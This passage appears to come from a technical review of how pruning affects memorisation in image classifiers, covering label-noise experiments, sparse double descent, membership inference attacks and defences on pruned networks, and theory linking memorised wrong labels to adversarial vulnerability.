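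The flagged images are all test images, which no network trained on, so no network could have memorised their labels. The study also does not measure memorisation scores. Pruning may change a test image's predicted label by erasing a memorised training image that the prediction depended on, or by weakening a distinction that thousands of training images support. If pruning mainly erases memorised labels, the flagged images should include an unusually large share of the 1,462 ImageNet test images that Feldman and Zhang found to depend on a memorised training image.

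The word "forget" in the title is also imprecise. The networks were pruned during training, so some may never have learned what the unpruned networks learned.

Two other collections of test images gave similar results. ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered photographs that its curators chose because classifiers get them wrong. At 90% sparsity, top-1 accuracy fell from 0.89% to 0.36%, a relative loss of 60% but a difference of only about 40 photographs. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's first five choices, fell from 7.56% to 4.47%.

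ImageNet-C contains ordinary test photographs with added blur, noise, fog and other corruptions. The pruned networks lost the most accuracy on impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. Pruning reduced accuracy on these images from 42.23% to 25.29%, a relative loss of 40%. (The text of the paper gives this loss for shot noise, but its table lists it under impulse noise.) For changes in brightness the relative loss was about 8%, not much more than the 5% that the same pruning caused on clean photographs. The extra sensitivity is therefore mostly to pixel noise. Adding noise to a photograph doesn't make it rare in the way that a photograph of an unusual dog is rare, so these results provide little evidence about the long tail.

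### Which classes lose most

Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, looked for a pattern in the losses. They trained 30 networks to recognise diseases on each of two large collections of chest X-rays, NIH-CXR-LT and MIMIC-CXR-LT. The number of training images per class ranged from under 100 to over 70,000, and one X-ray could show several diseases. They then set the smallest weights to zero in steps of 5%, up to 95% sparsity. They measured average precision rather than accuracy. Average precision is high if the network ranks X-rays with a disease above X-rays without it.

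Average precision over all classes first dropped significantly at 65% sparsity in the NIH collection and at 60% in MIMIC. It dropped earlier for rare diseases than for common ones. Holste and colleagues recorded the sparsity at which each disease had lost a fifth of its average precision, and the rank correlation between this sparsity and the number of training images was 0.61 for NIH and 0.93 for MIMIC. At 95% sparsity, rare diseases had also lost a larger share of their original average precision, with a rank correlation of 0.75 in both collections.

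Part of this second correlation probably comes from using average precision as the measure. A network that ranks X-rays at random has an average precision about equal to the share of X-rays with the disease. The score of a class that includes half of all X-rays therefore can't fall much below 0.5, while the score of a disease found in one X-ray out of a thousand can fall almost to zero. The correlation with the point at which a class first loses a fifth of its score is less affected, since most classes can lose that much.

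Frequency alone does not determine which diseases a pruned network loses. Average precision fell in a similar pattern for diseases that often occur together, even if one was much rarer than the other. Emphysema is far more common than pneumomediastinum (air in the middle of the chest), and Holste and colleagues would have expected a dissimilarity of about 0.58 between their curves from this difference alone, but it was 0.18. A plausible reason is that the network recognises the rarer disease partly by signs of the more common one, and can still detect those signs after more pruning.

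They also adapted the flagging rule to X-rays with several labels. They ranked the diseases in each X-ray by the networks' average predictions, once before pruning and once at 90% sparsity, and flagged the 5% of test X-rays on which the two rankings agreed least. The five rarest classes appeared 3 to 15 times as often among the flagged X-rays as among the others. Six radiologists then judged 240 X-rays, half of them flagged. They fully agreed with the given label for 55% of the flagged X-rays and 57.5% of the others, and they rated the flagged ones as somewhat harder to diagnose. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the study gives no firm evidence that pruning identifies wrong labels in medical images.

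Frequency can't explain losses in a dataset where every class has the same number of images. Good, Lin and colleagues, in *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (2022), used four such datasets, among them CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Recall is the share of a class's test images that the network labels correctly. For each class c with recall R and overall accuracy A, they computed

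B = (R − A) / A

before and after pruning, and fitted one slope α for the whole network, so that B after pruning is about α times B before it. If α is above 1, pruning has widened the relative gaps between strong and weak classes. If it is below 1, pruning has narrowed them. For magnitude pruning of a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10, they obtained these averages over 30 networks:

| Sparsity | Accuracy after pruning | α |
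| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 89.7% | 0.93 |
| 75% | 89.3% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 88.1% | 1.06 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 1.24 |
| 98% | 78.7% | 1.79 |

Heavy pruning did the most harm to the classes on which the network was already weak, while light pruning slightly reduced the differences between classes. At high sparsity, these differences tended to grow more in smaller networks than in larger ones.

Dividing by accuracy inflates α. In an example from the paper, two classes have recalls of 90% and 70%, and pruning lowers both by 20 points. The gap stays at 20 points, but α is 4/3 because overall accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from roughly 90% to 78.7% at the highest sparsity, which accounts for a factor of about 1.14 in α. The remaining factor of about 1.57 comes from the gap widening in percentage points.

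The results also depend on the scoring rule. When a network is trained with weight decay, the usual gradient-based pruning score includes the effect of that penalty. Good and colleagues subtracted this effect from the score. At 98% sparsity, their version had an α of 1.55 and an accuracy of 81.8%. It kept more accuracy than magnitude pruning and spread the loss more evenly.

A network can do poorly on a class because the images in it vary a lot, because they resemble another class or because many of them have doubtful labels. Only the first cause has much to do with rare examples. Neither class averages nor test images alone can distinguish these causes.

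### Training sets with known wrong labels

If a researcher changes the label of an ordinary cat image to "truck", a network trained on it that classifies the image as a truck has almost certainly memorised the label. The researcher can therefore detect memorisation from the network's predictions on the relabelled examples, without retraining thousands of networks.

Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, did this with five combinations of network and dataset, from MNIST to ImageNet. They changed up to 60% of the labels at random. They then trained each network fully, removed the smallest fifth of its weights, set the learning rate back to an early, larger value and trained again, repeating the cycle until few weights remained. (The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights.)

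Pruning to the best sparsity improved test accuracy in 11 of 13 settings with wrong labels and made no clear difference in the other two. For VGG-16, an image network trained on CIFAR-10, test error fell by 5.2 percentage points with 15% wrong labels, 16.1 points with 30% and 34.6 points with 60%.

At the best sparsity, the pruned VGG-16 no longer fitted many of the wrong labels but still fitted most of the original ones. In the unpruned network, the average training loss was only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on wrong labels than on original ones, so the network had fitted both almost equally well. At the best sparsity, the difference was 1.38 to 2.97. For comparison, a network that gives each of ten classes the same probability has a loss of about 2.3.

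But this happened only after heavy pruning. With more than a tenth of its weights left, a pruned ResNet-20 fitted the wrong labels slightly better than the unpruned network did. With almost no weights left, it fitted neither the wrong labels nor the original ones, so the difference in fit between them shrank again.

Longer training explains the gains from light pruning on datasets without added noise, but not the pruned networks' resistance to wrong labels. Each round of pruning nearly repeats the original training run, so a network at 89% sparsity has trained about ten times as long as the original. Jin and colleagues ran the same schedule without removing any weights. On datasets without added noise, these networks did at least as well as the pruned ones, with a small exception on MNIST. With wrong labels, they did worse than the pruned networks in 9 of 13 settings, and for VGG-16 their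 test error was 3.6 to 34.2 points higher.

Having fewer weights seems to be enough to produce that resistance, so pruning need not find the particular weights that hold the wrong labels. When trained with wrong labels, narrower networks, which have fewer weights from the start, came within about two points of the pruned networks' test error, and on MNIST some did better. Deleting weights at random also gave lower test error than magnitude pruning in 9 of 13 settings with wrong labels.

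Jin and colleagues also found that resetting the weights left after pruning to their values from early in training worked better against wrong labels than keeping their trained values. This fits with Feldman and Zhang's failed shortcut, in which the weights they kept still carried traces of examples that were not used to train the new last layer. Networks usually fit wrong labels late in training, so early weights should carry fewer traces of them.

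These results are also relevant to the classes that lose accuracy. Jin and colleagues argue that pruning harms groups of examples only at fairly high sparsity, and that the harm comes from having fewer weights in general. Hooker and colleagues found damage at lower sparsity, but they pruned within a single training run, so their pruned networks had no extra training to compensate for the missing weights. This may explain much of the disagreement. The two groups also measured different things. Jin and colleagues followed the loss on training examples, while Hooker and colleagues followed answers on test images.

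### Why test accuracy can fall, recover and fall again

Since light pruning doesn't make a network give up wrong labels, it can also make their effect worse. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20, 40 or 80% of the labels changed. They removed a fifth of the remaining weights in each round, reset the others to values from near the start of training and trained again. As sparsity rose, they found four phases:

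1. In the light phase, the network has weights to spare. It fits nearly all the training labels, right and wrong, and its test accuracy hardly changes.
2. In the critical phase, it has barely enough weights to fit all the labels. Training accuracy is still high, but test accuracy falls.
3. In the sweet phase, it can no longer fit the wrong labels, and test accuracy rises well above that of the unpruned network.
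4. In the collapsed phase, it can't fit the common patterns either, and accuracy falls on training and test data alike.

The shape of the decision boundary may explain why test accuracy suffers most in the critical phase, just before the network stops memorising. A network with plenty of weights can fit a small region around the cat labelled "truck" without misclassifying the neighbouring cats. With fewer weights, it may manage only a crude, wide region that includes some of the neighbours. With fewer still, it can't fit a separate region at all, and it classifies the whole neighbourhood as "cat". Nobody has measured these regions in these networks, so this is an interpretation.

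He and colleagues propose a different explanation, which they call learning distance. They measure how far training has moved the weights from their starting values:

D = ‖w_start − w_trained‖₂

The learning distance D counts pruned weights as zero. Earlier work suggests that a network has to move far from its starting point to fit wrong labels. On MNIST, D was largest roughly where test accuracy was lowest, as the explanation predicts. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy still dipped but D had no such clear peak, so learning distance doesn't yet explain the whole pattern. He et al. suspect that the peak is missing because rescaling the layers of such networks can leave their outputs unchanged, which makes distances between weights hard to interpret.

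With more wrong labels, the dip started at lower sparsity, presumably because fitting them takes more weights. Test accuracy was best at higher sparsity, generally above 90%. The curve had the same shape with magnitude, gradient-based and random pruning, and with several ways of retraining.

In a further experiment, He and colleagues restored the pruned weights, initialised to zero, and trained the full network a little longer at a low learning rate. The network soon fitted the wrong labels again. Pruning had prevented this only while the weights were missing, which is unsurprising because the wrong labels were still in the training set.

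Without added label noise, He and colleagues did not see the fall and recovery in test accuracy, perhaps because the effect is too small to distinguish from random variation. The dip also largely disappears if one uses each network's best test accuracy during training instead of its final accuracy, so a researcher who stops training early, before the network has fitted many wrong labels, may never see it.

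### Deleting the neurons that a memorised label needs

All of these methods remove weights without regard to what any particular example needs. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, worked in the opposite direction and asked how few neurons they had to delete to change a network's answer on one chosen example. They trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 clean examples, they searched for the neuron whose removal would most increase the loss on that example while disturbing the rest of the training set as little as possible. They set it to zero and repeated the search until the answer changed. (In most layers, "neuron" here means a whole filter.)

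On average, it took 5.1 neuron deletions to change the answer on a mislabelled example, compared with 15.7 for a clean one. Deleting the neurons for a mislabelled example also reduced accuracy on the remaining training examples less than deleting those for a clean one. The neurons were spread over several layers, and mostly the same layers mattered for clean and mislabelled examples.

The count of about five neurons per wrong label could be low even if those neurons don't store the label. If a mislabelled example sits in a narrow pocket, almost any disturbance to the network may push it out, whether or not the disturbed neurons hold anything specific to that example. Maini and colleagues tried to guard against this fragility by averaging the network's output over five noisy copies of each image, which probably reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

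They avoided the difficulty by choosing in advance which neurons should memorise. Their method, example-tied dropout, divides the neurons in each layer into two groups. Neurons in the shared group are active for every example. The program assigns each training example its own small, fixed set of neurons from the second group and switches that set on only when the example comes up in training. Because the shared neurons are trained on every example, they tend to learn common patterns. An example's own neurons can learn whatever those patterns get wrong about it. After training, the program switches off the whole second group, which amounts to pruning the neurons set aside for memorising.

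| | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels fitted, before → after | 100% → 0.1% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.3% → 3.1% |
| Clean examples correct, before → after | 100% → 99.2% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.9% → 90.8% |
| Test accuracy, before → after | 99.0% → 99.3% | 89.5% → 89.6% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

For comparison, an ordinary sparse network with 40% of its weights left still fitted 99.8% of the wrong labels in CIFAR-10. This agrees with what He and colleagues call the light phase, since 60% sparsity leaves plenty of weights for memorising. The training method made the difference, since the number of active neurons alone did not stop the network from fitting wrong labels.

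The method separates wrong labels from clean examples very well on MNIST and much less well on CIFAR-10. In a CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 with 10% wrong labels, the figures mean that the network lost about 4,800 wrong labels and about 4,100 clean examples. Maini and colleagues found that most of the lost clean examples were ambiguous, mislabelled in the original dataset, or exceptional images that a network has to memorise to classify correctly. The sink dog would very likely have been among them.

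Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 nevertheless rose by 3.4 points. The deletion also removed thousands of wrong labels that had been lowering it, so the gain doesn't show that the exceptional images were useless. To measure how much the exceptional images helped, one could run the method on a training set without added noise and then check accuracy on the test images that resemble the deleted ones.

Across the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, keeping more neurons in the shared group raised accuracy on clean examples from 84.2% to 95.0%, but it also raised the share of wrong labels that survived from 2.9% to 6.9%.

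### Whether pruning can separate wrong labels from rare examples

Random wrong labels should be the easiest kind for pruning to separate from the rest, since most of them conflict with many ordinary examples. When few weights remain, losing the label "truck" for an ordinary cat probably frees more capacity than losing the sink dog, which is unusual but doesn't conflict with the other dogs. If so, there may be a range of sparsity in which a network has lost most of the random wrong labels but kept many of its rare examples.

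None of these experiments shows how wide that range is, because Jin and colleagues compared the loss on wrongly labelled examples with the average loss over all original examples. If 2% of the original examples are rare and the loss on each of them rises by 2, the average rises by only 0.04. The pruned network could therefore forget nearly all the rare examples without changing that average much.

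The results for individual examples are less encouraging. Jin and colleagues picked out the training images in standard datasets, without added noise, whose loss rose most under heavy pruning. Most were correctly labelled but unusual, and only a fraction had wrong or ambiguous labels, such as a wild boar labelled "tusker". The images whose loss fell most under lighter pruning looked much the same. In both cases pruning seems to have affected the images because they were difficult, and neither a rise nor a fall in loss identifies a wrong label.

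Jin and colleagues have evidence that the images heavily pruned networks no longer fit are not very useful. They trained unpruned networks on 40% of CIFAR-10, including a group of these images equal to 1% of the full training set. Test accuracy was lower than when the same number of randomly chosen images replaced that group. Feldman and Zhang found that memorised ImageNet examples contribute slightly more than random ones, but the two results may be compatible. Feldman and Zhang removed about a third of the training set, while Jin and colleagues varied only the most extreme 1%, where wrong and ambiguous labels are likely to be most common. Even if a group of images is less useful than random ones, training on it can still improve accuracy.

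The effect of heavy pruning on test accuracy depends largely on what the hard examples in a dataset are. If many labels are wrong at random, a heavily pruned network can help filter out the mislabelled examples. Jin and colleagues removed every training example that their best pruned network misclassified, trained an unpruned network on the rest, and got test accuracy at least as high as the pruned network's. In a collection of X-rays with a few dozen examples of a rare disease, the same filter could remove those examples, which are the ones that matter most.

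A direct test would compare rare examples with mislabelled ones that have equally high memorisation scores, recording how many of each a network still fits at every level of sparsity. The mislabelled examples should include unusual images, since those are the ones people mislabel by mistake.

The smoothing argument depends on pruning reducing memorisation. In experiments with wrong labels, pruning reduced it only at high sparsity, often above 90%. Lighter pruning with long retraining sometimes made networks fit the hard examples more closely. Networks attacked at 50% sparsity may therefore have memorised as much as the originals.

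## Membership tests on pruned networks

Membership inference means deciding from a network's outputs whether a given example was in its training set. Researchers can apply it to any example, including the sink dog, whereas experiments with wrong labels detect memorisation only of examples that researchers have mislabelled. Membership inference is mainly a privacy attack. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has the disease. But a membership test can succeed only if training on an example left some trace in the outputs, so it also gives a rough measure of memorisation.

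### How a membership test works

A classifier gives each class a probability, and networks usually give the correct class a higher probability on examples they trained on. Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, define the confidence gap as

average confidence in the correct label on training examples − the same average on test examples

The simplest test guesses "member" whenever the model's confidence reaches a threshold. Suppose an attacker sets the threshold at 0.95 and tests 1,000 training photographs (members) and 1,000 other photographs (non-members). If 700 members and 500 non-members reach the threshold, the true-positive rate is 70% and the false-positive rate is 50%. The attacker correctly classifies 1,200 of the 2,000 photographs, or 60%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. If the attacker raises the threshold until only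 15 members and 10 non-members reach it, the false-positive rate falls to 1%, but the true-positive rate falls to 1.5%, hardly better than the 1% expected from guessing.

A single threshold is bad at finding rare examples. A network that has memorised the sink dog might give it a confidence of 0.90, while ordinary dogs that were never in the training set get 0.99. What gives the sink dog away is that networks trained without it would give it perhaps 0.20. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues published in 2022, makes this comparison. The attacker trains imitations of the target network, half of them with the photograph and half without. For each one, the attacker converts the confidence p into φ = log(p/(1−p)), fits a bell curve to each half, and computes

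Λ = (height of the "with" curve at the target's φ) / (height of the "without" curve at the target's φ)

If the two curves are centred on confidences of 0.95 and 0.20, each with a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale, and the target model's confidence is 0.90, Λ is about 460. For an ordinary dog, the two curves nearly coincide and Λ is close to 1.

Feldman's memorisation score measures how much more often networks label an example correctly when they have trained on it, so examples with high scores should be easy for a membership test to detect. Some examples with low scores may be detectable too. If training on a photograph raises a network's confidence in the correct label from 0.90 to 0.99, the network labels it correctly either way and the score is about zero, but a membership test may still detect the difference. Pruning can therefore change how well a membership test works without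 changing which labels the network has memorised.

### Pruning as a defence

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Against Membership Inference Attack*, proposed pruning as a way to protect training data. They write the gain of the best possible attacker as

gain = −log 4 + 2 · JS(outputs on members, outputs on non-members)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two sets of outputs have the same distribution. In that case the attacker can only guess. The formula doesn't involve pruning, and their reason for expecting pruning to lower JS is the intuition that a smaller network overfits less. The support for their claim is therefore experimental.

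They trained each classifier for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), then continued training on the same data with a penalty that pulled the weights towards a sparse copy in which all but the largest were set to zero. They tried several sparsities and chose the one at which the attacker, a neural network that saw the classifier's output and the correct label, gained least. Sparsity was 90 to 94% on the smaller datasets and about 70% on ImageNet.

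| Dataset and network | Test accuracy, original → pruned | Attack accuracy, original → pruned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 99.3% → 99.4% | 67.0% → 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.3% → 91.4% | 62.0% → 59.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 90.1% → 86.1% | 62.8% → 59.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 64.8% → 66.9% | 67.6% → 58.6% |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 64.1% → 57.7% | 66.2% → 62.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 73.5% → 74.1% | 69.9% → 63.5% |
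| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.8% → 69.3% | 66.2% → 61.3% |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 71.9% → 68.8% | 66.9% → 64.8% |

The attack became less accurate in all eight cases, though the MobileNetV2 networks also lost 3 to 6 points of test accuracy. The largest drop, on MNIST, is the hardest to trust because another MNIST result is strange. Wang and colleagues also attacked an MNIST network trained with differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example. The attack was right 78.5% of the time, more often than on the unprotected network.

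On CIFAR-10, the pruned VGG-16 still fitted 99.2% of its training labels, compared with 99.7% for the original. The gap between training and test accuracy, which nearly equals the average memorisation score, shrank only from 8.4 to 7.8 points. Pruning therefore seems to have lowered the network's confidence on its training examples without making it forget many labels. When Wang and colleagues also trained the pruned network to defeat an attacker, the gap fell to 3.7 points, attack accuracy to 54.7% and test accuracy to 89.2%.

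### How fine-tuning can restore memorisation

Yuan and Zhang studied the usual procedure of pruning a trained network and then fine-tuning it, and came to the opposite conclusion. They give two reasons to expect more memorisation. The more straightforward one is that fine-tuning trains the network again on examples it has already seen, including the rare ones. The other is that fewer weights have to produce equally good answers, which they think makes the network more sensitive to its training data.

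The experiments used four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and three tabular datasets, one each for hospital stays, purchases and location check-ins. They covered one unstructured and three structured pruning methods, at sparsities from 50 to 90%, and tested attacks on 255 pruned networks. Every network, pruned or not, was trained with early stopping and a penalty on large weights, two common defences against overfitting. The attacks used equal numbers of members and non-members of the training set.

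In most settings, a pruned network was easier to attack than the original if the two had similar test accuracy. The risk always rose at low sparsity, but at higher sparsity the attack sometimes became less accurate as the network did. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 70% of its weights removed, the attack gave a random member a higher score than a random non-member 75.5% of the time.

The main comparison isn't quite fair because Yuan and Zhang used their own stronger attack, SAMIA, on the pruned networks and a simple confidence threshold on the originals. Some of the extra risk may therefore come from the better attack. They also ran each experiment only once. However, the confidence gap widened in most settings, and that measurement doesn't depend on the choice of attack.

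SAMIA also uses the network's sensitivity to random noise, which it measures by adding ten slight noise patterns to an input and averaging how much the output changes relative to the size of the noise. In one ResNet-18, pruning hardly changed the confidence gap but increased the difference in noise sensitivity between members and non-members, and the attack still became more accurate. This is the closest that the membership studies come to adversarial vulnerability, but the connection is loose because the noise isn't chosen to fool the network.

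During fine-tuning, Yuan and Zhang's defence takes pairs of training examples, sorts the class probabilities for each from largest to smallest, and penalises differences between the two sorted lists. This discourages the network from being very confident on one example and unsure about another. Attack accuracy fell to around 50% in most settings, though the protection was weaker against an attacker who knew the defence and used it to train imitation networks. The penalty affects how confident the network is rather than which label it chooses, so a defended network could resist the membership attack while retaining all its memorised labels.

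### More rounds of fine-tuning

If fine-tuning restores memorisation, repeating it should increase memorisation further. *Defending Against Membership Inference Attacks on Iteratively Pruned Deep Neural Networks* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five rounds of pruning on three image and three tabular datasets. The pruning removed 50, 60 or 70% of the weights in total. To reach 60%, each round removed about 17% of the remaining weights. Each round ended with up to 21 epochs of fine-tuning, for a total of up to 105 epochs beyond the original training.

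At 60% sparsity, all eight attacks tested were more accurate on networks pruned in five rounds than on networks pruned in one. Five rounds also mean up to five times as much fine-tuning, so this comparison can't separate the effect of gradual pruning from that of longer training. LiRA also detected more members as the number of training epochs increased, so longer training on the same examples may be enough to explain the extra risk.

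Attack accuracies are easy to misread because they depend on the proportion of members in the data. SAMIA was right 80.2% of the time on a pruned ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but the data split implies that always answering "member" would be right about 73.2% of the time. In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a small change in the proportion of members could move the measured result on sparse networks anywhere between 0 and 1. LiRA's true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate is a safer measure because it counts members and non-members separately.

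Shang and colleagues tried to weaken memorisation during fine-tuning. They first estimated memorisation scores with little compute by dividing the training set into four or five parts and training one network on each. An example's score depends on how much more confident the network trained on it is than the others. These scores are crude because each network trains on at most a quarter of the data, so even ordinary examples may be unlike those it trained on.

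Their first defence sorts the examples by score and uses only a sliding window of them in each epoch, so the network trains on each example less often. The second penalises large weights up to 2,000 times more strongly than usual when the network trains on high-scoring examples. The third combines the two. Each cell in the table gives test accuracy, followed by LiRA's true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. Where they tried two sorting orders, the table shows results for the order with the lower true-positive rate.

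| Dataset and network | Early stopping and ordinary penalty only | Window | Strong penalty | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.5% / 14.0% | 85.8% / 2.3% | 79.3% / 2.0% | 80.4% / 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 63.9% / 51.4% | 59.1% / 16.0% | 50.1% / 2.6% | 53.1% / 2.7% |
| Location, two-layer network | 65.1% / 48.3% | 64.3% / 20.0% | 63.1% / 18.0% | 62.4% / 6.9% |

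The defences worked, but they reduced accuracy on the image datasets by 5 to 14 points. Feldman's theory predicts some loss when a network memorises less, but the penalty could also interfere with learning common patterns. When Shang and colleagues applied a strong penalty to every example, a CIFAR-100 network had 0.98% accuracy, no better than guessing among 100 classes.

### Why the studies disagree

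A fourth study found almost no effect in either direction. Bagmar, Maiya and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Lottery Ticket Networks*, pruned trained networks in one step, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and trained them again for as long as the originals. On CIFAR-100, the attack was right 74.4% of the time on both kinds of network. On ImageNet, it was right 94.4% of the time on the originals and 94.0% on the pruned networks. (On CIFAR-10 it did no better than guessing on either, so that result is uninformative.)

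| | Training of the remaining weights | Sparsity | Attack success on pruned networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Continued, with a pull towards sparse weights | About 70 to 94% | Lower than on originals |
| Bagmar and colleagues | Restarted from the initial weights | Several levels | About the same as on originals |
| Yuan and Zhang | One round of fine-tuning | 50 to 90% | Usually higher than on originals |
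| Shang and colleagues | Five rounds of fine-tuning | 50 to 70% | Higher than after one round |

The amount of extra training explains much of this pattern. The weights in Bagmar and colleagues' pruned networks had no more training than those in the originals, and the risk stayed the same. The risk usually rose with fine-tuning, and rose further with more of it. But Wang and colleagues also kept training on the same data, and the risk fell.

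Regularisation is the most likely reason for that exception. Wang and colleagues compared their pruned networks with originals that had no defence against membership attacks, so the push towards sparse weights may have provided regularisation that the originals lacked. Yuan and Zhang's originals already had early stopping and a weight penalty. Early stopping had ended their training once it no longer improved performance on held-out data, and fine-tuning then resumed it.

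Sparsity probably matters too, since networks lose planted wrong labels mainly at very high sparsity. Bagmar and colleagues also saw attack accuracy rise slightly and then drop as sparsity increased, a pattern that resembles sparse double descent. Sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues' ImageNet networks became harder to attack at only about 70% sparsity. The choice of weights to remove may also matter. In *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026), deleting selected neurons from a fine-tuned language model hid membership better than deleting random ones.

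The studies also measure attack success differently. Wang and colleagues report average attack accuracy, which depends mostly on ordinary examples, so it can fall even if pruning does nothing to protect the examples that a network has memorised most strongly. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 members in the threshold example are rare photographs that LiRA can identify with near certainty. If pruning made the network less confident about ordinary photographs, the threshold attack's accuracy might fall from 60% to 55% while LiRA could still identify all 20 rare ones.

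### Results for highly memorised examples

None of the four studies reports results for rare examples as such. Yuan and Zhang show that confidence gaps differ between classes, but a class average says little about one unusual dog. Shang and colleagues come closest, because they split LiRA's results by memorisation score. These are the true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, for networks pruned in five rounds:

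| Dataset | Low scores, ordinary fine-tuning | High scores, ordinary fine-tuning | Low scores, both defences | High scores, both defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.4% | 14.3% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 29.5% | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| CINIC (small photographs, ten classes) | 2.8% | 15.2% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Location | 30.3% | 46.2% | 6.2% | 8.7% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, LiRA detected high-scoring examples 1.5 to 5 times as often as low-scoring ones. The rates for the two groups are inconsistent with the overall figures for the same datasets. On CIFAR-100, for instance, the overall rate of 51.4% is higher than the rate in either group. The two sets of results must come from different runs or thresholds, so comparisons within each table are safer than comparisons between them.

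The high-scoring group contains at most 30% of each training set and presumably mixes rare examples with mislabelled ones. More importantly, every network in this comparison is pruned. The results show that strongly memorised examples remain the most exposed after pruning and fine-tuning, but they do not show whether those examples were more or less exposed before. The sink dog could have become easier to detect, as the average results for fine-tuned networks suggest, or been just as easy to detect in the original network.

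## Experiments that change what is memorised and then attack the network

Wrong labels and membership tests can show what a network has memorised, but not whether memorisation makes it easier to fool. Several groups have tested this in unpruned networks by changing what the network memorises and then attacking it. They gave training examples wrong labels, removed examples or softened their labels. The results matter for pruning because closing the pockets around memorised photographs makes little difference if the vulnerability comes mostly from elsewhere.

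### Wrong labels make the photographs around them vulnerable

If a network has memorised the label "truck" for an ordinary photo of a cat, an attacker can make it answer "truck" for a similar cat photo by altering that photo to match the mislabelled one. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a theorem.

The theorem covers problems with two classes and divides the data into balls. A ball of radius ρ contains every photograph within a distance ρ of its centre. Suppose there are K balls that together hold at least a share c₁ of all photographs, that each ball holds at least a share c₂/K, and that all the photographs in any one ball belong to the same class. Someone draws m training examples at random and flips each label with probability η. If

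m ≥ (K / (η·c₂)) · ln(K/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all these labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ against an attacker with a budget of 2ρ. Adversarial error is one minus robust accuracy.

Suppose there are 1,000 balls, each with a thousandth of the data, so that c₂ = 1. If 10% of the labels are flipped and δ is 0.05, the condition is m ≥ 10,000 × ln 20,000, or about 99,000 examples. Each ball contains about 99 training examples on average, about 10 of them with the wrong label. The chance that a particular ball has no wrong label is about 0.00005, so the chance that any of the 1,000 balls lacks one is at most 0.05. Any two photographs in the same ball are at most 2ρ apart, so the attacker can move every photograph onto a mislabelled one. With 1% of the labels flipped, the same guarantee requires about 990,000 examples.

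The theorem holds for any kind of classifier. Sanyal and colleagues describe an artificial classifier that is wrong only at the exact positions of the mislabelled examples. Its test error is practically zero, because a new photograph almost never coincides with a training example, yet an attacker can fool it anywhere in the balls. Good test accuracy therefore doesn't show that memorised wrong labels are harmless.

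To see the effect in a simple case, Sanyal and colleagues (2021) took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST and made 4,000 training examples by adding random noise to them. They flipped some of the labels, trained a small network and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD. In the published version of the paper, they report results for three amounts of image noise. With little noise, the copies of each digit were too alike for the network to memorise the flipped labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With a medium amount, adversarial error rose rapidly once the network began to memorise, while test error remained very low. With the most noise, the network fitted every label and both errors rose, adversarial error more than test error.

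They also followed one network through training. At iteration 20, it classified the correctly labelled examples well but had not yet fitted the ones with flipped labels. By iteration 160 it had fitted those too, and an attacker could find many more adversarial examples. Most of these lay close to mislabelled examples of the other class in the network's internal representation. Since the wrong labels were in the training set all along, this is good evidence that memorising them made the network more vulnerable, though longer training may also have contributed.

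Adversarial error also rose much faster than test error when Sanyal and colleagues increased the share of random labels in the full MNIST dataset and in CIFAR-10, with three network designs. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) estimated from the published curves for one of the CIFAR-10 networks that adversarial error reached 80% with 70% label noise at a budget of 0.001, and with 10% label noise at a budget of 0.004. A budget of 0.004 is only about one level on the 0-to-255 colour scale.

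### Why the theorem does not explain the experiments

Paleka and Sanyal call the theorem's conditions "extremely strong", because nobody knows whether real photographs form balls of this kind. They proved a more general version. Choose any bounded region that holds a share μ of the data, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If

m ≥ (8N / (μη)) · ln(2N/δ)

then any classifier that fits the noisy labels has an adversarial error of at least μ/4. But N can be enormous, because it grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For MNIST and a budget of 0.2, they estimate that the guarantee would need at least 10⁷⁸⁴ training examples, whereas the experiments showed a strong effect with about 50,000.

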